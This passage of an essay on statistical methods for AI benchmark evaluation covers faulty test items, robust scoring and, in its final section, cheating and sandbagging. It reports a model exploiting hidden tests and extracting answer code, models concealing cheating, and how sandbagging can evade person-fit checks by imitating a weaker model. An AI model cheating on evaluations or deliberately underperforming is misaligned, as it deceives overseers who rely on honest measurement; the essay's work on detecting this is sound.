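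*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) compared the binomial and beta-binomial models' estimates with something close to a known truth, rates calculated from human labels, although it studied AI judges instead of capability scores. The models used repeated ratings by the judges to estimate how often they accept wrong answers. The binomial model's interval missed the human-label rate in all 42 settings. The beta-binomial model's interval contained it in 19 of 21 settings on one benchmark, but in only 12 of 21 on a harder one.

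Accounting for the correlation also limits the harm from a broken task. It doesn't weight failures by how surprising they are, so a real failure counts as much as an equally consistent success.

### Rankings, levels and distances

A fault that affects every model equally does not change their ranking, however wrong it makes the scores. A ranking that stays the same when the estimator changes is therefore only weak evidence that either estimator is accurate.

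A trend can be robust even when the estimates behind it are uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) accounted for uncertainty in human task times and found that the doubling time of horizons changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. The horizons themselves were far less stable. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and allowing for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. If every horizon is too long by the same factor, all the points on a logarithmic chart shift up equally, so the slope and the doubling time don't change.

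Distances between models can change even when both the order and the general trend hold. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* found a flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Both are tenfold increases, and METR's chart shows them as equal steps.

Zhu's price study measured how such a change can affect a conclusion. The study estimated how fast the price of AI services has fallen for a given level of capability, which required measuring how much more capable each new model was than the last. Zhu used ten *anchor* benchmarks, which both older and newer models had taken, to place the models on the same capability scale. Zhu could test nine of these benchmarks for signs of contamination, and six behaved differently for models released at different times, which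 is consistent with leaked test items.

Zhu then rebuilt the scale without those six. The new ranking of models had a correlation of 0.998 with the old one, which most readers would take as proof that the flagged benchmarks didn't matter. But the estimated price decline shrank a great deal under two of the three ways of handling error in the capability estimates:

| Treatment of error in capability | Reduction in the annual price decline (log points) | 95% interval |
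|---|---|---|
| Use the estimates as if exact | 0.51 | 0.30 to 0.74 |
| Regression calibration | 0.40 | 0.23 to 0.59 |
| Plausible values | 0.17 | −0.32 to 0.67 |

For comparison, the study's main estimate of the decline was 0.51 log points a year, or about 40%. Removing the benchmarks hardly changed the models' ranking but narrowed the gaps between them. Under the first two treatments, the part of the price decline that came from rising capability fell by about half.

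The smaller figure may not be the right one. The pattern Zhu detected suggests contamination but does not prove it, and dropping six of ten anchors changes the scale for reasons that may be unrelated to leaked items. Removing whole benchmarks is also much cruder than reducing the weight of individual results. Still, the lesson applies to robust scores. If a robust fit and an ordinary one rank the models identically, an evaluator can safely use either to say which model is best. But the two fits can disagree about whether a model has passed a fixed capability threshold, because that depends on the model's level rather than its rank.

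## How to tell a faulty test item from a real failure

In one problem from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Marin and his neighbour Nancy each eat four apples a day, and the model must work out how many they eat in 30 days. The right answer is 240, but the answer key gives 150, so any model that answers correctly fails. Land and Bikel found the error in their audit of seven benchmarks and trace it to reasoning that has Nancy eating only one apple a day. The left column below shows this case, and the right column shows a model that gets the question wrong after an evaluator has corrected the key.

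| | Wrong answer key | Real failure |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 240 | 240 |
| Answer key | 150 | 240 |
| Model's answer | 240 | 150 |
| Entry in the response matrix | fail | fail |

Only the last row reaches the response matrix, so no estimator can tell the two cases apart from this model's results alone. More items would not help. Suppose a model fails 200 of 10,000 very easy items. Let f be the share of items with a fault that forces a fail, and r the model's real failure rate on the sound items. The chance of a recorded fail is then

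$$f + (1-f)\,r$$

and the likelihood depends on f and r only through this total. A test with 2% faulty items and a model that never really fails explains the results exactly as well as a perfect test and a model that really fails 2% of the time. So does any mixture of the two that adds up to 2%. A robust mixture can estimate the total, but anyone who then calls it the error rate of the test has assumed that r is zero.

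To separate f from r, an evaluator needs other evidence, and some of it is nearly free.

### Comparing the model with other models

The easiest evidence to check is usually already in the response matrix. If one strong model fails an easy item that forty others pass, the answer key and the grader evidently work, and the cause is probably the model or a fault in that run. If strong models fail an item that weak ones pass, the key is probably wrong.

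In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025), Truong, Tu and colleagues turn this into a way to find faulty items. Under the Rasch model, an AI model that passes one item is more likely to pass any other, so no two items should have a negative correlation. They therefore calculate each item's average correlation with the rest of the benchmark and send the items with the lowest values to an expert. Land and Bikel instead fit two curves to each item. In one, the chance of matching the answer key rises towards 100% as ability increases, and in the other it falls towards zero. If the second curve fits better, the item may be faulty.

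A tempting wrong answer can produce the same pattern as a wrong key. On a four-option question, weak models that guess will match a correct key a quarter of the time, while stronger models may all choose the same wrong answer. Land and Bikel acknowledge that response data can't be used to distinguish this from a wrong key. Their method flagged six of 165 questions from GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test that includes a question only if two independent experts answered it correctly. They treated those six keys as correct, which would mean that many strong models really did fail those questions.

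*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow et al., 2025) gives a clearer example. Someone stirs coffee with a pen and regrets the choice because "it got full of ink", and the model has to decide whether "it" is the pen or the coffee. The answer is the coffee, but most of the models tested in early 2025 got this wrong. The question is sound, so an evaluator who removed every item that most strong models failed would have removed evidence of a real weakness.

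Still, when every model fails an item, a fault in the item is often the more likely explanation. Land and Bikel inspected the 27 items on which all their generative models disagreed with the answer key. They judged 22 to have the wrong label and the other five to have two acceptable answers. All 27 came from benchmarks that ask which of two or more responses is better, where labels are easy to get wrong, so the proportion of faulty items may be quite different on other kinds of test.

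Comparison with other models can be most misleading in safety evaluations. WMDP tests dangerous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and counts a refusal or a wrong answer as the desired result. In Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026), an analysis of 100 models, WMDP scores correlated at −0.89 with general reasoning. Stronger models "fail" WMDP more often because they know more. A wrong answer key also makes stronger models fail more often, so a fault detector run on WMDP together with reasoning benchmarks could flag a large part of WMDP as faulty, even though those results are the ones a safety team most needs to see.

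The comparison also needs many models. Of the 100 items Land and Bikel ranked as most suspect, 98% had wrong labels when the ranking used 114 models, 90% when it used 29 and 71% when it used seven. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, because models from the same developer tend to make the same mistakes.

### Reruns and rewording

Running the model on the item again separates one-off failures from consistent ones. *DualEval* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) scores models and items together, but its data had only one response per model and question. The paper notes that it therefore could not separate capability from random variation between responses.

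If the model passes five reruns, the item is passable, and the original failure came from the model or from something intermittent, such as a timeout. If it fails all five, the cause is stable, but it could be either a wrong answer key or a gap in what the model can do. Five passes do not rule out a rare real failure, because a model that fails an item once in a thousand runs will pass all five reruns 99.5% of the time.

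Rewording takes more work because someone has to write the new version and check its answer. Another GSM8K problem has James hire a carriage for four hours, one of them free. The first paid hour costs $15, and "each hour after that is twice the cost". The key gives $75, which assumes $30 for each later hour. Most of the models, including every frontier reasoning model, doubled the price again for the last hour and answered $105. An evaluator could change the quoted phrase to "each hour after that costs $30". If the models then answered $75, the original wording would have caused the $105 answers, not an arithmetic error.

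If a model still fails when a question is reworded many times, and the answer to each version has been independently checked, a wrong answer key is very unlikely to be the cause. A single bad label cannot cause errors across a whole type of question. Vendrow and colleagues, for example, found that several models named the first event more than 85% of the time when asked which of two events happened second.

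A failure that disappears after rewording is harder to interpret than one that persists. The original wording may have been ambiguous, but the new version may also be easier. If the original wording was clear, a model that fails only on that wording has still failed, and a user could write the same sentence.

### Transcripts and experts

Some faults in test items can be found only by reading a transcript, which shows what the model did and not just whether it passed. Truong and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 model review the first 100 GSM8K questions along with model responses recorded on a public leaderboard. People who checked the questions found about 30 of them invalid. One was ambiguous, one had a wrong answer key, and 28 had grading problems, such as a grader that rejected "3 PM" because the key was "15:00". An expert who read only the questions and keys would have missed nearly all of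 these faults.

Transcripts can also expose false passes. AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark, includes a prompt for a story about a scheming South Asian "bird tech entrepreneur", where "bird" is slang for a woman. The prompt tests whether the model will write a negative stereotype. Models that missed the slang and wrote about actual birds got better safety scores than models that understood the request.

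However, a transcript does not always explain why the model went wrong, and a model that underperforms on purpose could write an innocent-looking one.

An expert can check that the question is clear, the key is right and the grader accepts any correct answer. This evidence takes the most effort to get, but it is the only kind here that can directly establish that an item is sound. If the item is sound, a fail on it has to come from the model or the run. The check depends on having the right expert. In one Thai exam question, a native speaker found that a scanning error had turned the numeral seven into the similar-looking three, which left no correct option.

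Experts also miss errors and disagree with each other. Mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems in FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard mathematics. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. AI reviewers, however, may make the same mistakes as the models under test. Land and Bikel used GPT-5.4 to judge whether labels were wrong. Removing GPT-5.4 from their panel of models barely changed the ranking of suspect items, but they note that this does not rule out errors common to the whole panel.

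### What item audits have found

Audits report both precision and fault rate, which are easy to confuse. Precision is the share of suspect items that turn out to be faulty, while the fault rate is the share of all items that are faulty. Land and Bikel's headline figure of 95% is the precision among their top 200 suspects, measured against GPT-5.4's labels. Their method flagged 874 items in all, of which 81% were mislabelled or had no single best answer. About 3% of the roughly 18,000 items it did not flag had the same faults, which is another 550 or so. An item can therefore be faulty even if this kind of screen does not flag it.

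In *Fantastic Bugs*, experts reviewed the 50 most suspicious items in each of nine benchmarks and confirmed faults in up to 84% of them. Truong and colleagues also tested several detectors on GSM8K. Earlier work had identified 88 of 997 questions as invalid, and no single detector found them all. The team's expert found 16 more invalid questions.

Vendrow and colleagues sampled questions from 15 older benchmarks and inspected every one that at least one model got wrong. On most of the benchmarks, more than half of the apparent model failures came from bad questions or labels. Real failures remained after the team fixed or removed those questions, and on most of the cleaned benchmarks, no model scored 100%.

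In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. This benchmark asks AI agents to add features to real software and grades them with hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) had recommended it only in February, and OpenAI has now withdrawn that advice. An automated filter read the instructions, the models' attempts and the tests, and flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Two separate reviews of those tasks followed:

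- AI agents with access to the code ran tests and investigated failed attempts several times, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
- Five software engineers reviewed each task and formed their own view before seeing the automated analysis. This review found 249, or 34.1%.

Some tests required details the instructions never mentioned, and some instructions left out requirements or pointed towards the wrong behaviour. These faults make good solutions fail. Other tests checked so little that incomplete solutions could pass, which was the main problem in 9.4% of tasks according to the engineers and 4.1% according to the agents. Without those tasks, the engineers' estimate of the share of faulty tasks is 24.7% and the agents' is 23.3%. *swe bench pro is even worse* describes an independent audit that puts the share of unsolvable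 tasks at 15% to 24%, so the estimates are closer than they first appear.

Epoch AI made an even larger correction to FrontierMath. According to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the new version, dated 12 June 2026, addresses errors in 42% of problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338.

| Benchmark | Auditor | Share of items with a fault |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, questions and keys (300 items) | Vendrow and colleagues | 9% |
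| GSM8K, including grading (100 items) | Truong and colleagues | about 30% |
| VQA v2.0, questions about images (600 items) | Vendrow and colleagues | 59% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | OpenAI | 27% to 34% |
| FrontierMath | Epoch AI | 42% |

The two GSM8K rows differ mainly because one audit counted grading errors and the other did not. An evaluator who corrects every question and answer key can still have a high fault rate if the grader is poor.

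These rates affect how likely a recorded failure is to be real. Suppose 9% of items have a fault that forces a fail, and the model really fails 1% of the sound ones. Then 91% of its recorded failures come from faulty items. If the evaluator repairs the test until only 0.1% of items are faulty, that share falls to 9%. Faults also affect rankings. Truong and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 had the third-lowest score on the original GSM8K and the second-highest on the revised version.

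### Why such rates break a small outlier share

The robust mixtures described earlier assume that perhaps 2% of results are outliers, which is reasonable for crashes and stray errors but not for a benchmark where a third of the tasks are broken. The table applies higher shares of forced failures to the earlier 1,000-item example, in which the model has an even chance of passing 100 items and nearly always passes the rest.

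| Share of results forced to fail | Error of the ordinary estimate | Error of the mixture (ε = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | −0.7 | −0.1 |
| 5% | −1.8 | −0.6 |
| 10% | −3.2 | −3.0 |
| 30% | −5.0 | −5.1 |

With 10% faults, the mixture loses almost all its advantage. With 30%, both methods predict that the model will pass less than 1% of the 100 harder items, but it passed 35. The mixture fails because, under its assumptions, very low ability is a more plausible explanation for 270 failures on easy items than rare accidents are.

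Assuming a larger share of outliers can also hide real failures on easy items. Suppose the evaluator assumes that 30% of results are outliers and that outliers always fail. A failure on an item where the model had an even chance then keeps only 54% of its influence. A failure that had a 1% chance of happening keeps about 2%, so it would hardly affect the score.

Models can also pass broken tasks. The best model passes 80.3% of SWE-Bench Pro. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passed every sound task would still need to pass about a third of the broken ones to reach that score. Some of those passes may be incomplete solutions that weak tests failed to catch, or solutions the model remembered from training. Land and Bikel found related evidence in one reward model (a model that rates other models' responses). It agreed with 78% of the answer keys their method had flagged as wrong,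 compared with 38% for similar models, which suggests it had learned the benchmark's errors or something closely related to them.

Faults of this kind also repeat across models, because a wrong answer key fails every model that answers correctly. The simple mixture does not account for this repetition, so it makes sense to repair or remove faulty items first and keep a small outlier share for the accidents that remain.

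### When the capability model lacks an ability

Some surprising results come from a sound item and a model performing normally. They look wrong only because the evaluator uses one number to describe several abilities.

Suppose a model has an ability of 2 on text and −2 on images, and nothing is wrong with the test items or the runs. It takes 90 text items and 10 image items, all with a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1, and passes 88% of the text items but only one of the image items. A fit with a single ability puts the model at about 1.4, which gives it an 80% chance of passing each item. Under that fit, no single image failure is surprising, because each had a 20% chance, but the chance of passing at most one of the ten is about four in a million. With a separate ability for images, that chance is about two in three.

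*Multidimensional* item response models allow for this. With two abilities, the chance of a pass is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\lambda_1\theta_1 + \lambda_2\theta_2 - z)}}$$

where z is the item's difficulty and each *loading* λ is the item's dependence on one ability. As Truong and colleagues show, two sound items can then have a negative correlation if their loadings differ enough. This can happen when an ability makes success on one item more likely and success on another less likely, as reasoning does on WMDP. Their own detector would flag such an item as faulty, which they acknowledge.

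Ai2 fitted a model of this kind to more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, without specifying what each benchmark was supposed to measure. Ai2 identified the two main abilities that emerged as general reasoning and safety. BBQ, a test of social bias that evaluators usually count as a safety benchmark, had a correlation of 0.85 with reasoning and almost none with safety. An AI model with good safety training that fails BBQ questions may therefore look anomalous on a safety scale simply because it mixed up who did what in the question.

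The fit predicted 79% of held-out answers correctly, compared with 70% for a method that used only the model's average on each benchmark. Part of that gain could come from estimating each question's difficulty, which a fit with one ability also does, so the comparison does not show how much the second ability contributed. Ai2 also found that the plain average was slightly better for ranking models on random held-out items.

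For whole benchmarks, the need for several abilities is clearest when people take the same tests as AI models. Most people do very well on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI and score near chance on the science questions of GPQA, while many AI models do the opposite. No single scale can fit both patterns, so an extension of the Epoch Capabilities Index uses four axes: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, work as an agent, and older question-answering tests. The four axes predict left-out scores much better than a single axis does, and neither pattern is an outlier under them.

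The four axes are less certain than that success suggests. The data fill only 6% of the table of test-takers and benchmarks. Repeated fits produced different axes until the analysts assumed that experts are at least as good as average people at everything and that new releases in a model family tend to improve. Even then, four of the ten fits placed people differently on the agent axis from the other six.

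Epoch AI's simpler approach is to publish separate indexes for different subjects. In September, its *AI in math* reported that GPT-6 Astra led the overall index with a score of 166. It scored 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. Judged by the overall index, some of GPT-6 Astra's software results might look like unexpected failures, but they are normal for a model with its software score.

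A fit with enough abilities can explain almost anything, including the effects of a broken grader on one group of tasks, so an evaluator could add too many. A missing ability should show up on many related items and in several models, so a single strange failure is not enough evidence to add one.

### How anomalies can hide one another

The most obvious way to find anomalies is to fit an ordinary item response model and look for results that have low probability under it. This works for one anomaly but can fail for several, because together they can shift the fit enough that they no longer look improbable. Statisticians call this *masking*. In the earlier worked example, an AI model passed 15 of 20 ordinary items and then failed some very easy ones (a = 2, b = −4). The table shows the ordinary fit as those failures accumulate.

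| Failures on very easy items | Estimated ability | Chance of each failure | Chance of each of the 15 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.01% | 65% |
| 5 | −1.09 | 0.3% | 25% |
| 7 | −2.44 | 4% | 8% |
| 10 | −3.52 | 28% | 3% |

After ten failures, the ordinary fit makes the failures look unremarkable and the model's 15 genuine passes look surprising. An evaluator who used it to look for errors would investigate the wrong results. The mixture estimate with ε = 0.02 stays near 1.1 until an eleventh failure, so all ten failures stand out under that fit.

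A common measure of surprise is the *standardised residual*, the gap between the result and the prediction divided by its expected spread:

$$\frac{x - P}{\sqrt{P(1-P)}}$$

In the ordinary fit, each of the ten failures has a residual of −1.6, which few people would bother to check. Each has a residual of about −160 when measured from the mixture's estimate. Person-fit statistics combine such residuals across all of one model's results.

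In *DualEval*, Li and colleagues showed masking in real AI results. They took the results of 18 models and changed between 0.5% and 5% of them from fail to pass, choosing places where a weak model had failed a hard item. They then looked for the changes using residuals from a fit to the original data and from a fit to the altered data. Residuals from the fit to the original data ranked a randomly chosen altered result above a randomly chosen untouched one more than 99.5% of the time. Residuals from the fit to the altered data did better than chance but missed more of the changes, because that fit had partly adapted to the false passes. The test was somewhat easy, since the team altered only results where a pass would be very surprising. They also planted successes instead of failures, although masking works the same way for both.

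Evaluators seldom have a clean earlier fit, but they can approximate one. Land and Bikel first estimated the models' abilities using only the 16,300 items whose results agreed with the general ranking of models, then kept those abilities fixed while they examined every item. This limited how much the suspicious items could distort the ability estimates used to assess them. A robust fit similarly limits the influence of such items, but without a separate first step.

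All of these methods need most of the data to be sound. In an earlier draft of *Fantastic Bugs*, Truong and colleagues simulated 100 models and 200 questions, about half of which favoured weaker models. Only the method that estimated each question's discrimination reliably found these questions. The correlation method, which had worked well on real benchmarks, did no better than chance. When a test has as many bad questions as good ones, agreement with the rest of it no longer indicates that a question is sound.

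When faults are rarer, a robust fit can make real failures easier to find. In the 1,000-item example with 2% forced failures, about 20 of the failures are on easy items, and each has a weight of about 0.2. An evaluator could read those transcripts in an afternoon. But if nobody reads them and some of the failures are real, the robust score is a worse warning than the ordinary score, which would at least have fallen.

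## Cheating and deliberate underperformance

Cheating and sandbagging both produce results that misstate a model's ability, which is the usual reason for discounting a result. But a safety team needs to know if a model tampered with a grader or deliberately failed questions it could have answered, and no capability score contains that information.

### GPT-5.6 Sol

In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had not yet released. METR detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. It defines cheating as improving performance by exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or using disallowed strategies, instead of solving the task within the expected limits. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits into its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden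 source code that spelled out the expected answer.

METR normally scores such runs as failures. This time it also reported what happened under the two alternatives.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Score as failures | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Remove | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Score as successes | beyond 270 hours | none given |

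METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The estimate depended too heavily on which runs METR caught and how it scored them. 270 hours is also far outside the range its tasks can measure. METR calls anything above 16 hours unreliable, and even the interval around the lowest estimate extends well past that.

Removal might look like the neutral choice, because it doesn't require a decision about whether cheating counts as success. In the likelihood equation for the horizon,

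$$\sum_i w_i (x_i - P_i) = 0$$

scoring a cheating run as a failure sets x to 0, scoring it as a success sets x to 1, and removing it sets the weight w to 0. So removal is the limit of what a robust estimator does to a result it distrusts. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it left METR with no data at all on several long tasks, which were among the most informative in the suite. Few results then remained to show where the model's success rate drops off. That is why the top of the interval is nearly 900 times the bottom, compared with 8 times when cheating counts as failure. The upper end, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

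A robust mixture would not have corrected the estimate. It discounts a pass only if the capability model gave that pass a low probability, and strong models' curves are so shallow that passes on long tasks are not very unlikely. A model with an 11.3-hour horizon and the same slope as Claude Opus 4.6 has a 36% chance of passing a 30-hour task. With ε = 0.02, a pass gained there by cheating would keep 97% of its influence. METR found the cheating by examining what the model did, and the pass or fail results alone would not have revealed it.

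### Three answers to three questions

Suppose a model attempts ten tasks of about 20 hours each. It cheats on six, solves one honestly and fails the other three. Its success rate is 10% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if cheating counts as success, and 25% if the evaluator removes the six cheating runs.

The 10% is how often the model succeeded within the rules when it was free to break them. It is a lower bound on what the model could do honestly, since the model might have solved some of the six tasks it cheated on if the loopholes had been closed. The 70% is how often it succeeded by any means in this environment. The 25% is its success rate on the other four runs, used as an estimate for the six on the assumption that it would have done equally well on them.

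That assumption is doubtful, because a model may be more likely to look for a loophole when it is stuck. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, describes an experiment in which some leading models cheated in a majority of cases on impossible versions of common benchmarks. If GPT-5.6 Sol also cheated mostly on tasks it could not solve, 71 hours is too high and 11.3 hours is closer to its real ability, but if it took shortcuts on tasks it could have solved, 11.3 hours is too low. An evaluator could find out which is true by closing the loopholes and running those tasks again.

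The 270-hour figure does not show that GPT-5.6 Sol can do nearly seven working weeks of software development, because real projects rarely have the answer hidden in their files. But the passes the model got by finding such answers are relevant to whether restrictions will stop it from reaching a goal.

METR had to base its conclusions about risk on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art and would not enable fully automated AI research. This judgement was reasonable but not fully independent, because OpenAI supplied the scores and had to approve METR's post. METR understood that the approval was meant to protect confidential information, and says it did not change any conclusions as a result.

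METR also found the model's overt cheating somewhat reassuring, because it suggests that OpenAI would detect worse tendencies too. METR would worry more if a future model misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to evade detection. However, Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that in tests by Apollo Research, another safety group, GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested far less often than its predecessor did. It may have been less aware of the tests, or better at hiding its awareness.

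### How common cheating is

Hamin and Edelman searched CAISI's old evaluation logs and found that models had succeeded by cheating in at least 0.1% to 4.8% of logs, depending on the benchmark and the type of cheating. Attempts were much more common. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that every model checked in AISI's own cybersecurity tests tried to cheat at least once. GPT-5.4's rate of attempts was 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. An outlier share of 2% may therefore be far too small for some models and benchmarks.

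Cheating also clusters on particular tasks. On CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known software flaws, CAISI found that several models had used the same loopholes on the same tasks. When many models pass a hard task by cheating, an item response model estimates that the task is easy, so a failure by a model that didn't cheat looks anomalous. A mixture is fairer here because it would discount that failure, whereas an ordinary fit would sharply lower the model's score.

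Evaluators cannot rely on the models to report their own cheating. AISI found that models did not consistently acknowledge cheating when asked, described it as wrong less than half the time, and often did not mention it in their written reasoning.

### Person-fit statistics

Sandbagging is harder to detect than cheating because a deliberate failure can look exactly like a genuine one. One possible sign is that a model fails easy items but passes hard ones. Psychologists look for such patterns with *person-fit statistics*, which measure how well one test-taker's results match the item response model's predictions for someone of that ability.

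The best-known person-fit statistic, l<sub>z</sub>, starts from the logarithm of the likelihood of the model's results. It subtracts the average value for a model of the same ability and divides by the standard deviation. As Sinharay shows, the difference simplifies to a sum of (x − P) log(P/(1 − P)). Under the two-parameter model that logarithm equals a(θ − b), which is the quantity t that the biweight and Huber estimators use. So

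$$l_z = \frac{\sum_i (x_i - P_i)\,t_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i t_i^2 P_i (1 - P_i)}}, \qquad t_i = a_i(\theta - b_i)$$

A value near 0 is typical, and a strongly negative value means the results are much less likely than usual for a model of that ability. Failing an easy item or passing a hard one lowers the value.

Models B and C in the small table at the start have the same percentage and the same estimated ability, 1.10, but B failed item 3, which is moderately easy, and C failed item 1, the easiest.

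| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Sum | l<sub>z</sub> |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t | 4.1 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 0.2 | −1.8 | | |
| Model B | 0.07 | 0.23 | −0.82 | 0.09 | 0.25 | −0.18 | −0.2 |
| Model C | −4.03 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.25 | −3.18 | −2.8 |

Nearly all of C's low value comes from item 1. The biweight gives that item zero weight at this ability because its t is above 4. A robust score therefore excludes the same result that makes the person-fit statistic low enough to signal a problem.

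With many items, l<sub>z</sub> would follow a standard bell curve if the evaluator knew the model's true ability. In practice the evaluator has only an estimate, which has already adapted to the odd results, so the values spread less widely and a textbook cutoff catches too few cases. Tom Snijders proposed a correction in 2001, and Sinharay derives a simpler formula for it. The correction reduces the variance under the square root to

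$$\sum_i t_i^2 P_i(1-P_i) - \frac{1}{I}\left(\sum_i a_i t_i P_i(1-P_i)\right)^2$$

where I is the total information in the test. In the example this only changes the variance from 1.33 to 1.32. There is also a version of the correction for biweight and Huber estimates, so an evaluator can use a robust score and a person-fit statistic together.

Person-fit statistics are less vulnerable to masking than residuals on single results. When a model passed 15 of 20 ordinary items and then failed ten very easy ones, each failure looked unremarkable under the ordinary fit. But l<sub>z</sub> from the same fit is about −19.5, because no single ability can account for both the passes and the failures. A value this low shows that something is wrong, though it doesn't identify which results are responsible.

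### A test on 192 models

In August, the UK AI Security Institute published a large study of this approach, *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected the responses of 192 language models to eight safety benchmarks and fitted a two-parameter model to each. They then tested whether l<sub>z</sub> could detect sandbagging on 196 items from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests that a safe model should refuse.

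They induced sandbagging with a system prompt that told a model it was being evaluated and should behave with maximum caution. Some models did this on every item, some only on their weakest category of harm, and some only when a trigger phrase appeared. The team flagged a run if its l<sub>z</sub> was −0.87 or lower, a cutoff that also flags 10% of ordinary models. On a standard bell curve, the 10% cutoff would be −1.28, which would have flagged fewer runs, consistent with Sinharay's argument.

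| Where the model changed its behaviour | Runs flagged by l<sub>z</sub> |
|---|---|
| Its weakest harm category | 28 of 31 (90%) |
| Items with a trigger phrase | 29 of 30 (97%) |
| Every item | 11 of 31 (35%) |

The statistic does worst when a model changes its behaviour on every item, because the model then looks like an ordinary one with a different ability. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues added a second check for this case, which estimates ability from 40 items and compares it with the model's earlier estimate. That check flagged 84% of such runs, and the two checks together caught 94% to 97% of runs in each group. But a newly built model has no earlier estimate to compare against, and new models are the ones that evaluators most need to check before release.

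These high detection rates come from a narrow test. HarmBench counts a refusal as a pass, so the extra caution *raised* the models' scores, by a median of 1.69 units of ability when it applied to every item. The experiment therefore shows that l<sub>z</sub> can detect a model that acts safer than usual under evaluation. It included no capability tests, where a sandbagging model would hide what it can do by failing. It also used only prompted models, not models trained to sandbag or to avoid detection. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that prompted models may be easier to catch.

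*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) gives reason to take that caveat seriously. One team trained models to underperform, and a second team that tried to identify them could not reliably tell them from benign models.

A flag is also far from proof of sandbagging. Suppose one model in 50 sandbags selectively, and the statistic flags 90% of those models and 10% of the rest. Among 1,000 models, it would flag 18 sandbaggers and 98 others, so only about 16% of the flags would be correct. Many of the false alarms may come from weak models. *Measuring Competency, Not Performance* (2025), which applied a person-fit statistic to medical benchmarks, found that low-ability models were disproportionately likely to show anomalous patterns. A flag is best used as a reason to read the model's transcripts.

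### Sandbagging under a robust mixture

Under the ordinary estimate, a sandbagging model can easily lower its score. In the 20-item example, failing one very easy item lowered the estimate from 1.10 to 0.62. The mixture removes almost all of that effect, which is an advantage when a developer's safeguards depend on whether a model's score passes a threshold.

Whether the advantage remains depends on how widely the model underperforms. The table uses the earlier 1,000-item test, in which 900 items are very easy for the model. It shows each method's error in estimating ability and the l<sub>z</sub> calculated from the ordinary estimate.

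| What the model does | Error of the ordinary estimate | Error of the mixture (ε = 0.02) | l<sub>z</sub> |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberately fails a random 2% of items | −0.7 | −0.1 | −8 |
| Deliberately fails a random 10% of items | −3.2 | −3.0 | −12 |
| Imitates a model whose ability is 3.2 lower | −3.2 | −3.1 | 0 |

When the model deliberately fails 2% of items, there is a strong case for discounting those failures, because the evaluator wants to know what the model can do and the mixture estimate comes much closer to that than the ordinary one. But an evaluator who reports only the robust score will publish a nearly correct number without learning that the model deliberately failed about 20 questions. For a safety team, those failures could matter more than the score. Most of those questions receive low weights, so an evaluator can still find them by checking which items were discounted.

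When the model deliberately fails 10% of items, the mixture's score is almost as wrong as the ordinary score, as it was when faults caused 10% of results to fail. The person-fit statistic still strongly flags the problem. All three methods fail when a model imitates a weaker one. If it fails the items a weaker model would fail, and at the same rate, its responses fit the item response model perfectly.

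A model can lower its estimated ability without imitating another model that carefully. If the model that passed 15 of 20 ordinary items deliberately fails three more, its estimated ability falls from 1.10 to 0.41 under both the ordinary fit and the mixture. That drop is bigger than the one the very easy item caused in the ordinary fit, but l<sub>z</sub> is exactly 0 because all 20 items are alike. A model with an ability of 1.10 would pass 12 or fewer by chance about one time in ten. So robust estimation protects best against the clumsiest sandbagging, which is also the easiest to notice without it.

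Deliberate underperformance is especially hard to detect on dangerous-capability tests because evaluators usually score them separately. If a model deliberately fails 20 biology questions in a suite of 2,000, those failures affect only 1% of the suite and may stand out. On a test made up of only those 20 questions, the model fails everything, as would a model that didn't know the answers. Comparing its biology results with its results elsewhere could raise suspicion, but a real gap in its knowledge would produce the same pattern.

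A model that knows nothing should get about 25 of 100 four-option multiple-choice questions right by guessing. The chance of getting ten or fewer is about one in 7,000, so a score that low suggests that the model recognised the right answers and avoided them. Neuropsychologists use the same reasoning to catch patients who fake memory loss. If the item response model includes a 25% floor for guessing, no ability level can account for such a score. But a mixture model that estimates its own outlier share might hide this evidence, because an outlier component that always fails could easily account for the score.

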